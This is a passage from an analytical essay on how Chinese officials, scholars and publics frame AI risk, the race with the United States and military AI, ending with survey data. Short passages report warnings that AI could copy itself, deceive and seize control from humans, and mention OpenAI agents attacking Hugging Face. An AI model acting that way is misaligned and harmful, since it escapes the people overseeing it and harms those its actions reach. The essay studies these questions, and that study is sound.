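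In April 2026, Chen listed six kinds of threat to China in Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, including foreign-backed subversion, separatism, "hegemonic coercion" and great-power competition over technology. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) quotes him on the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI had helped combine intelligence, recognize targets and support decisions. Chen thought this showed AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilization. He wanted security work to move from reacting to threats to "proactive shaping", which the Trivium analysts take to mean that Beijing will keep building leverage over others.

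His longest treatment of AI appeared on 13 September 2026, again in the internet regulator's magazine. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance") reproduces the opening, in which he calls AI the "main battlefield" (主战场) of global technological competition and a "new track" (新赛道) for strategic rivalry between major powers. He then quotes Xi's instruction about the initiative. Further on he tells readers to recognize AI's opportunities and "seize the first chance" (抢占先机), while also recognizing its risks. The financial site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks") gives the risks in full:

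1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, so that some countries and groups can find weaknesses in bulk and threaten China's critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies gather data with AI, and Chinese users give away secrets by typing them into foreign products.
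4. Countries with an advantage in AI use sanctions lists, export controls, technical standards and closed software to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automatic decisions cause harm for which nobody is clearly responsible, and the law can't keep up.
6. AI transforms warfare.

American power is prominent in the list. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as markers of the new stage in cyberattacks. The Polish report on his article had him saying that others were already using models from Anthropic and OpenAI as weapons. In the Chinese, he more cautiously calls the models a sign that AI is raising the "level of weaponization" (武器化水平) of hacking tools, and says separately that some countries and groups can now attack in this way.

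The fourth risk is the danger claim, which closely matches what the foreign ministry told foreigners in 2023. Chinese officials therefore make this complaint to each other as well as to the developing countries they are courting. Like the ministry, Chen complains about present injuries, mainly export controls and espionage.

Several outside readers noticed how political Chen's idea of risk is. Bloomberg's report, published in The Business Times as *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, points out that he sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* ("China's state security minister warns that AI could threaten Communist Party rule"), goes further. He thinks Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries,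 and that Chen was warning both Chinese companies and foreign rivals that Beijing would never trade political security for an international safety agreement. Gao seems right about the contest, but his reading of the warning may be too strong, since Chen also asked for more international cooperation and governments often state firm positions before talks.

China Daily reported the article in English for foreign readers three days later. Its *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) openly describes the threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", but leaves out the names of the American models and the war with Iran. In the Chinese article, Chen's remedies begin with upholding the Party's overall leadership, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* ("China's state security minister Chen Yixin raises six AI risks"). In the English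 report, they begin with closer coordination among government departments. The report ends with Chen's hope that AI will "better benefit the people and the world". English readers get the same argument with less about the Party and America. Some of this is ordinary shortening, and anyone who reads Chinese could find the original online.

### Two meanings of 安全

English speakers usually distinguish safety (freedom from accidents) from security (protection against enemies). The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both. When Chen writes about 政治安全 ("political security"), he means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. An engineer who writes about the 安全 of an AI system may mean that it works as intended and won't hurt anyone.

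The political and technical senses of 安全 can conflict. Chinese rules require companies to censor chatbots so that they echo the Party's positions. A chatbot that accurately described the 1989 killings in Beijing would be a failure of 安全 in the political sense, but not a technical malfunction. A foreigner who hears that China takes AI 安全 seriously should therefore ask what officials are testing for. Still, some regulatory powers can serve both purposes. A regulator that can withdraw a chatbot for political reasons can also withdraw one that helps people make poisons.

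The phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控), China's official standard for technology, has a similar double meaning. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to use secure and controllable technology for about three-quarters of their information systems by 2019, and foreign suppliers understood this as an instruction to buy Chinese. The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, set up under the 2017 plan, used the phrase differently in its 2019 *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance principles for the new generation of AI"). There it is one of eight principles for responsible AI, alongside fairness and respect for privacy, and refers to systems that people can understand, audit and supervise.

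Xi used the phrase in his Shanghai speech of July 2026, and Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure AI is secure and controllable") shows how broad its meaning can be. The commentary begins with biased algorithms, misused data and the need to keep AI under human control. Near the end it repeats Xi's complaint about countries that place their own 安全 above everyone else's, where the word can only mean national security. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, published articles emphasizing different sides of the idea within six months. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) ("Safeguarding high-quality AI development with high-level security"), published in June, opens by calling AI a key variable for national security. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) ("Speed up building a secure and controllable system of AI development"), published in December, starts from the economy and calls security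 and controllability a precondition of high-quality development.

English speakers also blur the distinction between safety and security, sometimes deliberately. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to put more emphasis on crime and national security.

### Danger in the technology itself

Chen's six risks do not include AI escaping human control. Other officials do write about that risk, most clearly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide for companies and regulators published under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. The first version, from September 2024, already says in a short item under ethical risks that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people.

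In the 2025 version the regulator kept this list and added, in a passage that Mint (2026) quotes in a Wall Street Journal report, that AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could lead it to compete with humanity for control. The regulator also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles. The 2026 version came out on 14 September, the day after Chen's article. The regulator had speculated about future AI in 2025, but according to Mint it now described current systems as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive.

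This is fairly good evidence that some Chinese officials see danger in AI itself, apart from what foreigners might do with it. A regulator concerned only with censorship and American spies would have little reason to include a passage on machines that replicate themselves. The evidence is limited, though, because the framework is guidance and not law, the regulator has also issued it in English, and a warning about future systems places no burden on Chinese companies today. The worry also appears outside the regulator. Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance") that scholars have treated AI too much like an ordinary social risk. Weng asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundant safeguards. In July 2026, Qiushi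 published a commentary by Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool").

If AI can escape its developers' control, it can do so in China as well as in the United States, and the regulator makes no exception for Chinese systems in the 2025 passage. Fear of losing control therefore supports the claim that the world is safer if China leads only when combined with a claim that Chinese developers are more careful, as Amodei says of American ones. The framework warns of the danger but does not say that China is better at avoiding it.

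Chinese officials have not concluded that they should slow down. According to Mint, Beijing was alarmed after Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution read Chen's September article as a sign of the same impatience. Dima (2026), in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* ("China warns of AI risks"), a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, reports Chan as saying that Beijing needs to move faster in using AI to find its own weak points. Moving faster makes sense if the danger is a foreign hacker with a better model, but much less sense if the danger is the model itself.

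### What the armed forces fear

Chinese military writers have worried for years about falling behind the United States. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, said of AI that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. He saw a chance for China to overtake stronger forces while the technology was changing. In a July 2019 defence white paper, the government admitted that its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It warned that they faced technological surprise and a widening gap between generations of technology, and, like Liu, it proposed catching up.

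Chen makes the same argument about the Iran war. He writes that whoever uses algorithms to see more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely "can grasp the initiative on the battlefield" (掌握战场主动权). Xi uses the same word for initiative when he discusses developing and governing AI. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) describes Chen's April article as a sign of Beijing's concern that AI could change the balance of power. Chen's sentence would apply equally to the American military, and nothing in it suggests that either country's advantage would be good for anyone else.

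Military writers also sometimes see danger in the technology. In July 2025, three contributors to PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that humanoid robots on the battlefield could kill indiscriminately. They called for legal and ethical research but did not propose giving up such robots.

### Whether officials mean what they write at home

There is some reason to think that Chinese officials are more candid with each other than with foreigners. In the Chinese texts, they admit that China is behind, talk about seizing advantages, and put the Party's survival ahead of broader risks. None of this would help a diplomat win support in a country such as Kenya, and people are usually more believable when they say things that embarrass their own side.

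But officials also perform when they speak at home. Chen begins his September 2026 article by telling readers to study Xi's statements on AI under eight headings. In the 2025 article, he says the essence of cybersecurity is confrontation, and the essence of confrontation is a contest of offensive and defensive capabilities. Xi said this almost word for word in a 2016 speech. Chen may well agree, but a minister would repeat Xi's words either way.

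The security minister also has an institutional interest in describing AI as dangerous, since calling it mostly harmless would weaken his case for funding. He wants a platform for supervising AI security and stronger security reviews, which would probably give his ministry and its allies more to do. This interest makes his warnings weaker evidence. The same is true of American officials and contractors who invoke China to win money and contracts.

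These texts are also public. Chen's magazine released his article online on a Sunday, and foreign newspapers covered it within a day, shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI. If Gao is right, foreign rivals were among the intended readers. Xi's remarks to the Politburo are closer to private speech, but Xinhua chose which of them to print.

The domestic texts are better evidence of what the Chinese state will do. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) explains that the Party generally treats what appears in Qiushi as a political guideline. A provincial official who reads in Qiushi that China must seize the initiative will look for AI projects to fund, even if the author was only flattering Xi. So the wording about self-reliance and commanding heights matters whatever anyone privately thinks.

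These texts also help answer a question the speeches to foreigners left open, whether officials secretly believe that the world would be safer with China ahead. At home, saying so would offend no foreign partners and would please their superiors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official who believed it would say so in one speech out of ten abroad but in one article out of two at home. Someone who began with a 50% chance that he believed it should lower that to about 47% after a speech abroad that didn't mention it, and to about 33% after an article at home that didn't. Chen comes nearest to the claim when he says that AI should serve the well-being of all humanity, but he presents this as an aim for AI, not as a result of a Chinese lead.

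The one-in-two figure may be too generous. Chen's readers want to know how China can catch up and how the Party can stay in power, and few of them need persuading that a strong China is good for the world. The government wrote in its arms control white paper that a stronger Chinese military always strengthens peace, and officials who take this for granted may assume the same about AI.

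## What Chinese scholars argue, for and against

Chinese officials may think a strong China is so obviously good for the world that they don't need to argue for it. Scholars have to give reasons, so their articles are more likely to contain the full case that AI would be safer if China led. Some scholars come close to making it. Others think no country can protect itself from AI by being ahead, and a few seem to hold both views.

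### The case for China as the safer power

*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li Yan, 2026) makes the case most sharply. Li directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large Beijing think tank that advises China's leaders. Foreign analysts generally regard it as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. The essay is about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public for fear of misuse. Anthropic gave access only to selected users, including the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. Li calls this "an exclusive AI club" and an attempt to stay ahead through monopoly, and calls China "a defender of global AI security".

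Li's reasons are mostly about institutions. Li argues that the United States has let a few technology companies decide what to build and who may use it. The Chinese state, by contrast, can mobilize resources for large projects and has experience governing digital technology, and the country has an enormous market in which to apply AI. Li concludes that China can regulate AI while developing it, whereas Western countries develop first and regulate later.

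Li has a point about who decides. Anthropic, a private company, chose which governments could use a model that could find security holes in everybody's banks and power grids, and it left most of them out. But it's hard to see what Anthropic should have done instead. Publishing the model would have ended the monopoly, but it would also have given the model to any criminal who could download it. A government could have made the choice instead, but a Chinese ministry with such a model would probably have kept it from most foreigners too.

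The argument from institutions has a different weakness, because a state that can mobilize a whole country can use that power to race as well as to enforce safety rules. Li seems to want both, saying that China doesn't see itself as a strategic competitor but also urging it to "seize the initiative in institutional competition".

*三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("Three global initiatives and a new approach to the global governance of AI"; Zhang Dongdong, 2024) relies more on China's intentions. Zhang, who teaches in the school of Marxism at Dalian Maritime University, builds the argument on three initiatives on development, security and civilization that China has announced since 2021. Zhang argues that Western countries put their own development first, want "absolute security" (绝对安全) for themselves and expect civilizations to clash, while China wants common development, "universal security" (普遍安全)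 and civilizations that learn from one another. Zhang calls China's position a "triple transcendence" (三重超越) of the Western view.

Zhang judges the United States mainly by its conduct, such as export controls, sanctions and technology alliances, but judges China mainly by the wording of its initiatives. An American who compared the Bill of Rights with China's treatment of dissidents would reach the opposite verdict just as easily. Zhang also complains that more and more countries insist that their own values are superior and that governance rooted in their own culture is best. This is a good description of self-exception, and it also fits Zhang's own argument fairly well. Zhang is less hostile to America when discussing practical steps, calling both countries leaders in AI security and saying they should make use of their official talks.

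Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach and strategic practices in advancing global AI security governance"), say more about what China has done. They work at another school of Marxism, in Chengdu. They trace much of the world's insecurity to American hegemony, arguing that the United States treats AI as a source of power, organizes its allies against China and puts AI to military use. For example, they assert that America used AI in cyberattacks on Russia during the war in Ukraine, citing only another Chinese article.

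They write that China has always acted as a responsible major country. Their examples include a supercomputing centre that China gave Zimbabwe, Chinese security software in Southeast Asia, and DeepSeek's open models, which they say offer latecomers a way to catch up. They also cite the Chinese regulator's safety framework and a statement on loss of control from an international dialogue in Shanghai. Only the last two concern the dangers of very powerful AI, and China can claim only part of the credit for the statement because the dialogue was international.

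Liu and Xu add that development is the foundation of security, since a country without technical breakthroughs can't solve the safety problems that come up as it develops. American laboratories have long defended building powerful models similarly. The argument has some truth, because researchers learn a lot about a system's faults by building it. But the argument could justify almost any pace of development.

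Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to officials, puts the most weight on openness. *China's AI Strategy*, Di's essay first published in Chinese in September 2025, compares American companies to Daoists seeking immortality. In Di's account, they keep their models closed and hope that one will suddenly become godlike, while Chinese companies gradually improve mines, ports and hospitals and give their models away. Di thinks these free models keep frustrating the American companies' hopes of a monopoly.

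But Di wants China to win. He would use state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, including military systems. He says China should treat this as "land-grabbing" (跑马圈地) and accept losses if necessary. The aim is to gain the data and money of the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States. He likens the plan to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. A country that adopts a free Chinese model under diplomatic pressure escapes an American monopoly but gains little independence.

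Di comes close to arguing that China's approach to AI is safer. If superintelligence is the main danger, a country that builds better tools for mines is less dangerous than one that tries to build superintelligence. But Di doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive, so he has no reason to praise China for avoiding it, and he names DeepSeek as a Chinese company that is also pursuing general AI. He also expects AI to divide humanity into people who control it and people whom it controls, and to destroy jobs in China as well as in America, and a Chinese victory wouldn't spare the Chinese from either.

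Chinese officials often say that China has no tradition of hegemony, but these four texts hardly mention that reason. In the democratic-lead argument, being ahead makes AI safer because it gives the leader time to be cautious. Even these texts, the fullest Chinese versions, leave out that premise. None proposes that China should build the strongest models and then use its lead to be careful. Li, Zhang, Liu and Xu want China to have a larger part in making the rules, and Di wants it to win markets.

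### AI in American and Chinese nuclear command

*美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI armaments on strategic stability between China and the United States"; Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, 2025) provides an unusually clear example of self-exception, because it discusses similar technology in both countries' hands within a few pages. Ding works at an institute for global security governance in Shanghai, and Jiang at Fudan University. They use two standard ideas from nuclear strategy. A crisis is stable if neither side has much to gain by striking first. An arms race is stable if one side's new weapons don't drive the other to build more.

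They think American AI threatens both kinds of stability. It could help the United States find China's missile bases and submarines by analysing data from satellites, drones and sensors, and it could improve American missile defences. An American president who expected to destroy most of China's missiles and intercept the rest might be tempted to strike first, and Chinese leaders would build more missiles if they feared this.

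AI in nuclear command could also turn a crisis into an unplanned war. The United States says a human will always confirm any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ding and Jiang doubt this offers much protection. They cite a Carnegie Mellon University team, supported by the American military, that cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Commanders under so much pressure will rely on the machine, which people tend to trust too much anyway. Operators of Lavender, an AI system Israel used to choose targets in Gaza, said they did little except approve its choices.

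The machine may also be wrong. Its makers have little data on nuclear crises to train it on, and an enemy could feed it false signals. It may fail to identify whether an attack on a base with both conventional and nuclear weapons is meant to start a nuclear war. Ding and Jiang add that American engineers who regard China as an adversary may build their hostility into the system, making it more likely to recommend an attack.

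A few pages later, the two authors advise China to improve its own early-warning and command systems. They say better systems would lengthen the time available for decisions (延长决策窗口期), make analysis more accurate and reduce the risk of misjudgement. The advice comes under a heading about using intelligent technology to improve China's arms, though the sentence giving it doesn't mention AI.

| | American nuclear command | Chinese early warning and command |
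|---|---|---|
| Time | commanders must decide faster | leaders have longer to decide |
| Accuracy | poor data, false signals and bias lead to misjudgement | better analysis prevents misjudgement |
| Human judgement | commanders trust the machine too much | no warning at this point |
| Effect on a crisis | more likely to escalate | more stable |

Both descriptions of time could be true of the same system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile will land in 30 minutes and officers need 20 minutes to work out what their sensors are showing. Their leader then has ten minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 20 seconds, the leader has nearly the whole half-hour to think or telephone the other side, but could also launch a counterattack sooner. The choice depends on the country's war plans and the leader's nerves, and Ding and Jiang give no reason to think that Chinese leaders would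 use the time better. Chinese and American systems would also have much the same sources of error. China has no more experience of nuclear attacks to train a system on than America does, and an American hacker could feed false signals to a Chinese system.

China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first might justify part of the double judgement. A leader who keeps that promise can wait for an actual explosion before retaliating, so a false alarm is less likely to start a war. But Ding and Jiang mention the promise only when explaining why American surveillance worries China, whose deterrent depends on missiles that survive an attack. They don't connect it with Chinese command systems. The promise would also offer less protection if China planned to fire as soon as its sensors reported incoming missiles, because a leader misled by a false alarm would believe the other side had struck first.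 Better early warning makes such a plan more practical. Ding and Jiang know that launching on warning is dangerous, and suggest that China could press all nuclear powers to give it up.

A better justification for treating the two countries' surveillance differently is that America has a much larger arsenal and more extensive missile defences. American AI that hunts for missiles could therefore plausibly threaten China's ability to retaliate, while Chinese AI is much further from posing the same threat to the United States. But this isn't evidence that tired Chinese officers would trust a screen any less than tired American officers would.

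Ding and Jiang cite a classic article on the security dilemma by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, and they warn of a spiralling arms race. But in their account, the United States starts the spiral and China is "forced" (被迫) to respond, with measures including intercontinental and hypersonic missiles, drones, electronic warfare and better ways to hunt submarines. An American planner who read this list could say that the next American programme was forced too. Ding and Jiang also hope that China's armed forces can "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车), which goes beyond making up for a weakness.

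Ding and Jiang's proposals are fairer than their diagnosis. They want both countries to keep nuclear weapons under human control, test their systems strictly, improve their crisis hotlines, and agree not to use immature technology or attack each other's nuclear AI systems. These limits would make little sense if only American systems could fail. But Ding and Jiang also want China to gain a dominant say (主导权) over international rules for military AI, so that it can restrain American hegemony. This is a claim that China should lead on governance, and unlike most Chinese officials, they make it openly.

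### Writers who see a shared danger

Other Chinese scholars apply one standard to both countries. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) published their essays in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* through a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

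One of them, Sun Chenghao, discusses nuclear command very differently from Ding and Jiang. He thinks a complete ban on AI in this area is unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits. He proposes that experts divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and look for the risks at each one, so that the two governments could then agree on red lines. He would start from Xi and President Biden's November 2024 agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons, and invite Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle. He doesn't expect quick progress, because neither country wants to reveal much about its nuclear forces, but he hopes the two can learn to see each other as "co-risk bearers".

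Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, says in the same collection that the real question is whether China and the United States can behave responsibly enough to prevent a crisis, and "not simply who leads in AI capability development". Xiao worries most about AI in cyberattacks and biology, where small groups might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, but also fears that governments will mistake technical failures for hostile acts. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how this could happen. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether OpenAI had lost control of them or Washington had sent them.

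This argument weakens the case for either country's lead. If an accident at a Chinese or American laboratory can harm people in both countries, being ahead is at best partial protection. But a defender of a democratic lead could accept everything Xiao says about shared risk and still think it matters what kind of country leads, since that country will have more influence over how the most dangerous systems develop.

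Xiao and colleagues are more critical of Washington than of Beijing. Xiao asks Washington for a "shift in mindset" but asks nothing similar of Beijing. Xiao (2026) discusses distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to approximate a larger one, in the South China Morning Post article *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models this way. Xiao replies that the legal status of distillation is unclear and that American firms have used similar methods on each other. Xiao worries more that governments will use security as an excuse to exclude others. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to China's "secure and controllable" standard.

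Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai, who also contributed to the Tsinghua collection, compares the two countries' paths to AGI and points out that nobody knows which technical approach will succeed, when it will succeed, or how it will affect society. AGI is usually treated as a matter for engineers and companies, with the state only supporting or regulating them, but Lu thinks this assumption no longer works for a technology so uncertain and expensive. His point about uncertainty should trouble anyone, Chinese or American, who wants a lead for the sake of safety, because a country could be ahead on one path and then discover that the other one mattered.

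Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of the China–US AI contest under Trump 2.0"), blame the United States for most of the rivalry. They argue that Washington's aim has changed from staying ahead to locking the gap in place (锁死差距), with controls on chips, algorithms and the movement of researchers. They describe China's push for independence and open-source models as a response. These points are close to Ding and Jiang's.

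On military AI, however, Lu and Cai describe a security dilemma that works in both directions. Because outsiders can't see how an AI weapon works or what it can do, planners assume the worst and use that assumption to justify more weapons of their own. Other countries copy them. Lu and Cai also admit that Trump's White House, despite its rhetoric against regulation, kept some risk-management rules for federal agencies, which they would probably have left out if they only wanted to depict America as reckless. They want China and the United States to work together on risk research and crisis management.

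Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, opens with American alarm "close to panic" over Chinese models, but Cai's answers are more measured. Asked whether American pressure would make China's AI industry stronger, Cai said it might, but it could also entrench the technological gap if China only produced inferior substitutes. Asked whether Americans were rejecting AI, Cai said they were adopting it quickly while worrying about its effects and distrusting both companies and government.

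The interviewer also offered a contrast like Di's, in which America pursues the frontier and China pursues applications. Cai found some truth in it but called it "excessively binary". American companies are also trying to bring AI into manufacturing, and China is investing in frontier models and basic research. If Cai is right, China's practical style is a poor reason to expect it to avoid the dangers of very powerful systems, because it is building such systems too.

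Like Sun, Cai thinks the most urgent task is to keep AI from causing military miscalculation, and wants humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Cai also suggests that the two countries develop common tests for dangerous models, Chinese and American, without sharing secrets. The tests could check, for example, whether a model makes it easier to build biological weapons or whether AI agents depart from human goals while carrying out a task.

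Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University and one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance, belongs on both sides of this debate. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology as *Let’s Talk It Through* (2026), he divides the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and calls loss of control the most concerning. He says that humans must keep ultimate control of AI and that the world must avoid a stage in which AI improves itself without human engineers. He mentions that more and more people in the industry are wondering whether to pause, but when the interviewer asks whether a pause could work, he describes the danger again and doesn't answer.

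Xue nevertheless comes closer than the others to saying that the world needs China to lead. He says that China and the United States are the two countries at the frontier, and that there is little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance at present, which "makes China’s leadership all the more important." He thinks no other country is as proactive in guiding AI, and attributes this to China's political will and sense of responsibility.

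Xue's claim is about governance, and he doesn't say that the strongest models should be Chinese. His claim is also easier to test than most, because part of his reason is that America is doing too little, so his conclusion ought to weaken if America did more. American conduct could do much less to change Zhang's conclusion, which rests on China's values. Xue's other reason, China's responsible character, has the same problem, and the interviewer in Pekingnology repeatedly invites him to praise Chinese policy. An American scholar could make a parallel argument from Chinese secrecy, and that argument should also weaken if China became more open.

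### How typical these writers are

Ten texts can't represent Chinese scholarship. Most of the writers study international relations, and none of them builds AI systems for a living. Three of the ten texts come from Tsinghua University. Nobody seems to have counted how often Chinese scholars make each of the four claims about AI and power. A useful count would draw articles at random from Chinese journals, including technical ones, and record which articles discuss AI risk without mentioning the United States.

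Government money influences what these scholars study. Ding and Jiang had a grant from Shanghai's social science programme to examine AI in America's nuclear forces. Zhang had one from the Ministry of Education for work on American strategic narratives and Chinese countermeasures, and a scholar with that assignment is unlikely to conclude that those narratives are right. The National Social Science Fund supported Liu and Xu, and nine of their 38 references are to Xi's books, speeches and messages or reports of them. Schools of Marxism exist partly to teach the Party's ideas, so their staff would probably praise China's approach whatever they privately thought. Many American scholars also take government money, including from the Pentagon, but they can more safely publish conclusions their government dislikes.

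Censorship limits the evidence Chinese scholars can use as well as the conclusions they can draw. Ding and Jiang could read about American nuclear systems in Pentagon statements, a bill before Congress and American newspapers, but they rely largely on Chinese state media for information about Chinese weapons. Even a fair author would find more faults in the American systems with these sources. This may explain part of the contrast between their accounts of American and Chinese nuclear command, though they could have noticed that their general points about human psychology apply to everyone.

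None of the ten texts describes Chinese dominance of AI as a danger, but because of censorship, that omission is weak evidence of what scholars believe. Their choices within the permitted range are more informative. Xue could warn about losing control of AI in the Party's own newspaper, and Lu and Cai could write in a Chinese journal that each side's defences frighten the other. Scholars can evidently discuss shared dangers without claiming that China is the safer power, so those who make the stronger claim are probably not just repeating a compulsory line. Talk of shared danger isn't reserved for foreigners either, since Xue's warning appeared in a Chinese newspaper, while Li's attack on American hegemony appeared in English. Still, Xiao wrote about cooperation just before Trump's visit to Beijing, when that message suited the Chinese government.

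Translators further narrow what readers who don't know Chinese see. The newsletter that translated Di took its headline from his comparison with Mao and put his call for subsidies and diplomatic pressure directly underneath, though his essay also has long passages on a stock-market bubble, the future of universities and a café run by robots. In her introduction, Rebecca Arcesati writes that Di's concern for flexible institutions partly reflects a wider debate among influential Chinese experts, but readers couldn't tell that from the headline. Pekingnology, another newsletter, chose Xue's interview because American and Chinese officials were about to discuss AI safety. Depending on which of the two pieces they read, readers might think that Chinese scholars mainly want to conquer markets or mainly fear losing control of AI.

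## Surveys and experiments on how the two publics see each other

Published articles reveal little about what ordinary people think. Bronfenbrenner got his idea of a mirror image from talking to strangers in the Soviet Union. Researchers can now survey thousands of Chinese and American people, and they have found plenty of mutual suspicion, but they have asked much less about AI. None of the surveys discussed here includes a question on whether AI would be safer if the respondent's own country led.

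### Chinese views of the United States

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Tsinghua University centre that holds unofficial AI talks with Brookings, has surveyed Chinese adults online three times since 2022, with between 2,000 and 2,662 valid responses each time. The centre's founding chair was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and one of its stated aims is to spread China's policy positions. But it also publishes answers the government may not like, such as the 55.6% of respondents in 2024 who said that China gave too much foreign aid.

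In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), 87.6% of respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development. Only 8.2% thought it wanted healthy competition, and 6.4% that it wanted to cooperate for shared prosperity. In the 2025 edition, the share who saw containment fell to about 79%, while the share who saw healthy competition rose to 13% and the share who saw cooperation rose to 15%.

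The survey itself may account for part of the change. In 2025 CISS added neutral and "don't know" options to some questions. It also ran an experiment in which three of four groups read news about trade between the two countries before answering questions about the United States. The group that read nothing gave the United States an average of 41 points out of 100, compared with 35 after negative news, 48 after positive news and 50 after neutral news. Opinions that differ by 15 points depending on what people have just read are not very firm. Four-fifths of respondents said they learned about other countries from news reports.

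Respondents to the 2025 survey also rated the threat to China from 17 possible dangers, two of which concerned AI, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Threat to China | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 |
| Taiwan Strait situation | 3.23 |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 |
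| Uncontrolled general AI and superintelligence | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 |

Competition with the United States ranked first and uncontrolled AI thirteenth. Chen Yixin's six risks similarly included foreign technology restrictions but not loss of control. Still, about three in ten respondents thought uncontrolled AI was a high or very high threat, and its average rating was higher than nuclear war's. Neither AI question named a country, so the answers do not show whether Chinese people think AI is more dangerous in American hands. Someone worried about AI in biology might have been thinking of American laboratories, Chinese ones or terrorists.

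A question in the first survey came closer to testing for self-exception. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2023) reports that in November 2022, more than a third of respondents blamed tension between the two countries on the United States alone, and only about 3% blamed China alone. But most chose an explanation that involved both countries, such as conflicting interests or different ideologies. These answers were more even-handed than the Chinese foreign ministry's statements to foreigners about American hegemony.

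Chinese respondents distinguish Americans from their government, as Bronfenbrenner's Soviet acquaintances did. In CISS's 2024 survey, 81% had an unfavourable view of the American government, but 82% were neutral or favourable towards ordinary Americans.

American organizations have found similar suspicion in surveys of the Chinese public. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports on a survey conducted with the Carter Center in the spring of 2025. Only 17% of respondents considered the United States a friend, and respondents wanted their government to combine cooperation with containment. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, based mainly on 2,506 interviews between October 2025 and January 2026, describes the Chinese public as seeing the United States as both a threat to national security and a possible partner.

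The Chicago Council's respondents were also divided over whether China should seek global dominance or share leadership (Broomby, 2025, *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance*, NPR). This is awkward for Chinese diplomats, who say that China will never seek hegemony, and it suggests that respondents were not just repeating the official line. But the question was about leadership in general, and someone might want China to dominate trade without wanting it to have the only superintelligence.

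### American opinion

The American figures on AI instead measure whether people trust their own government to regulate it. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners did, compared with only 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, according to IT-Online. The case for a democratic lead depends on Americans using that lead well, but many Americans are not confident that their government can even regulate AI at home. The party gap suggests that respondents were judging the Trump administration at least as much as American institutions. If so, Democrats' trust might rise under a president they liked, even if the laws that are supposed to make American power safe stayed the same.

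Lin and Ralston (2026) argue in *The Elusive Consensus* that Americans, too, disagree among themselves about competition with China. So comparing "the American view" with "the Chinese view" hides disagreement within both countries.

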